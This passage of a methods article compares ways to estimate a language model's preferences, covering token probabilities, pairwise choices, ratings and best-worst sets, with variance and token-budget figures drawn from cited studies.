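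Call the probability of an option at that token b. It varies between runs because the preceding words vary. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of b equals the long-run share of choices, and that

variance of a sampled choice = variance of b + average of b(1 − b).

The last term is the noise added by drawing one answer at random, and reading b directly removes it. In their data, the average variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for probabilities, a ratio of 24. Estimating the model's sensitivity to price within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, took 93 runs per price with choices and 5 with probabilities. A margin of 5 per cent took 383 and 16. With the newer GPT-5.2, the reduction was about sixfold.

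The saving can be larger for a one-letter answer without reasoning, because b hardly varies between runs. If the model chooses an option with probability 0.731, 20 samples estimate that probability with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while one call that returns token probabilities gives it directly. Two such calls, one for each order, could replace the 20 answers per pair that Mazeika and colleagues collected. Token probabilities also help when a model picks the same outcome in all 20 samples. Its probability could then be 0.99 or 0.9999, which imply gaps of 4.6 and 9.2 logits, and the samples can't distinguish the two.

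Token probabilities can also distinguish between answers that receive the same rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B score chatbot answers from 1 to 9. The most probable scores tied in 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama. In those tied pairs, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, identified the better answer with 72 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Llama. Using a 99-point scale was less effective, with ties in 20 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for Llama.

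This may explain why studies disagree about whether ratings can replace pairs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that ratings averaged in this way tended to score texts better than pairwise comparisons did, and at a lower cost. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) compared pairs with a single discrete rating per option and consistently got better scores from the pairs.

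### When token probabilities are missing or misleading

A simpler method is to ask the model for its probabilities, but the answers can be badly wrong. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o how likely it was to buy each brand, it gave Pampers a probability of 42 to 49 per cent across the whole range of prices. When asked to choose, it almost always picked Pampers if they were cheaper than Huggies, and picked them less often as their price rose further, so the stated probabilities showed almost none of the model's sensitivity to price.

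Token probabilities are a poor guide to strength of preference once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had gpt-oss-120b check claims against evidence, write its reasoning and then give one of four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. The model had already reached the verdict in its reasoning, so the final token only repeated it. A researcher who treated these probabilities as strengths of preference would conclude that every preference was overwhelming.

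Averaging over many runs still gives the right share in that case, but each run gives no more information than an ordinary sample. When a provider hides the reasoning, the researcher can't look for an earlier token where the choice was still open. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem on one benchmark, where brief written reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length.

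Forcing a one-word answer makes the relevant token easy to find but can alter the choice. In Sun and Zhang's study, it made demand for Pampers more sensitive to price. Some providers return no probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a pair but not for a choice from 100 labels. Switching providers to get probabilities can also change the results. Xu had to switch, and the same model with the same prompts gave a different verdict in 22 per cent of cases.

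### One budget, three formats

Suppose a researcher has 140,000 input tokens for 100 outcomes, uses the prompt lengths assumed above, and samples the model's answers without letting it reason first. The figures in the table apply if the outcomes are close in utility and the scale parameter is 1 in every format. The figures for ratings also depend on where the outcomes fall on the scale, so they are calculated for outcomes near a utility of 2.

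| Format | Answers | Standard error of a utility gap | Chance of correctly ordering two outcomes half a logit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2,000 | 0.45 | 87% |
| Best-worst sets of four | 1,400 | 0.32 | 94% |
| Ratings, centred cut points | 2,500 | 0.51 | 84% |
| Ratings, generous cut points | 2,500 | 1.33 | 65% |

The best-worst sets give about as much information as 4,000 pairwise answers (1,400 sets × 2.83 answers per set), twice as many as the same number of tokens would produce with pairwise questions. Ratings do nearly as well as pairwise choices when the model uses the whole scale, but little better than guessing when it gives nearly everything a 7.

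The advantage of best-worst sets depends on the model answering them about as consistently as pairs. If comparing four outcomes makes its answers noisier, so that the scale parameter falls below about 0.7 of its value for pairs, pairs give more information per token. No published study appears to have measured this ratio for a language model's own preferences. Longer descriptions also reduce the advantage. When the outcomes are conversations of 300 tokens, best-worst sets give about 1.5 times as much information per token as pairs. The advantage rises to about 2.7 times if the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before either kind of answer, though it may well reason for longer about four outcomes than about two.

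When utilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a randomly chosen pair gives about half as much information as when utilities are nearly equal, because many of the answers are predictable. Asking mostly about pairs with similar utilities recovers some of the lost information.

If token probabilities are usable, the researcher could rate every outcome once using 5,500 tokens and compare 750 pairs in both orders using 105,000. The remaining 29,500 tokens would be enough for 295 best-worst sets. Adding this third format would probably help more than further repeats, since adding instruments raised reliability much more than adding repeats did in Hung's data.
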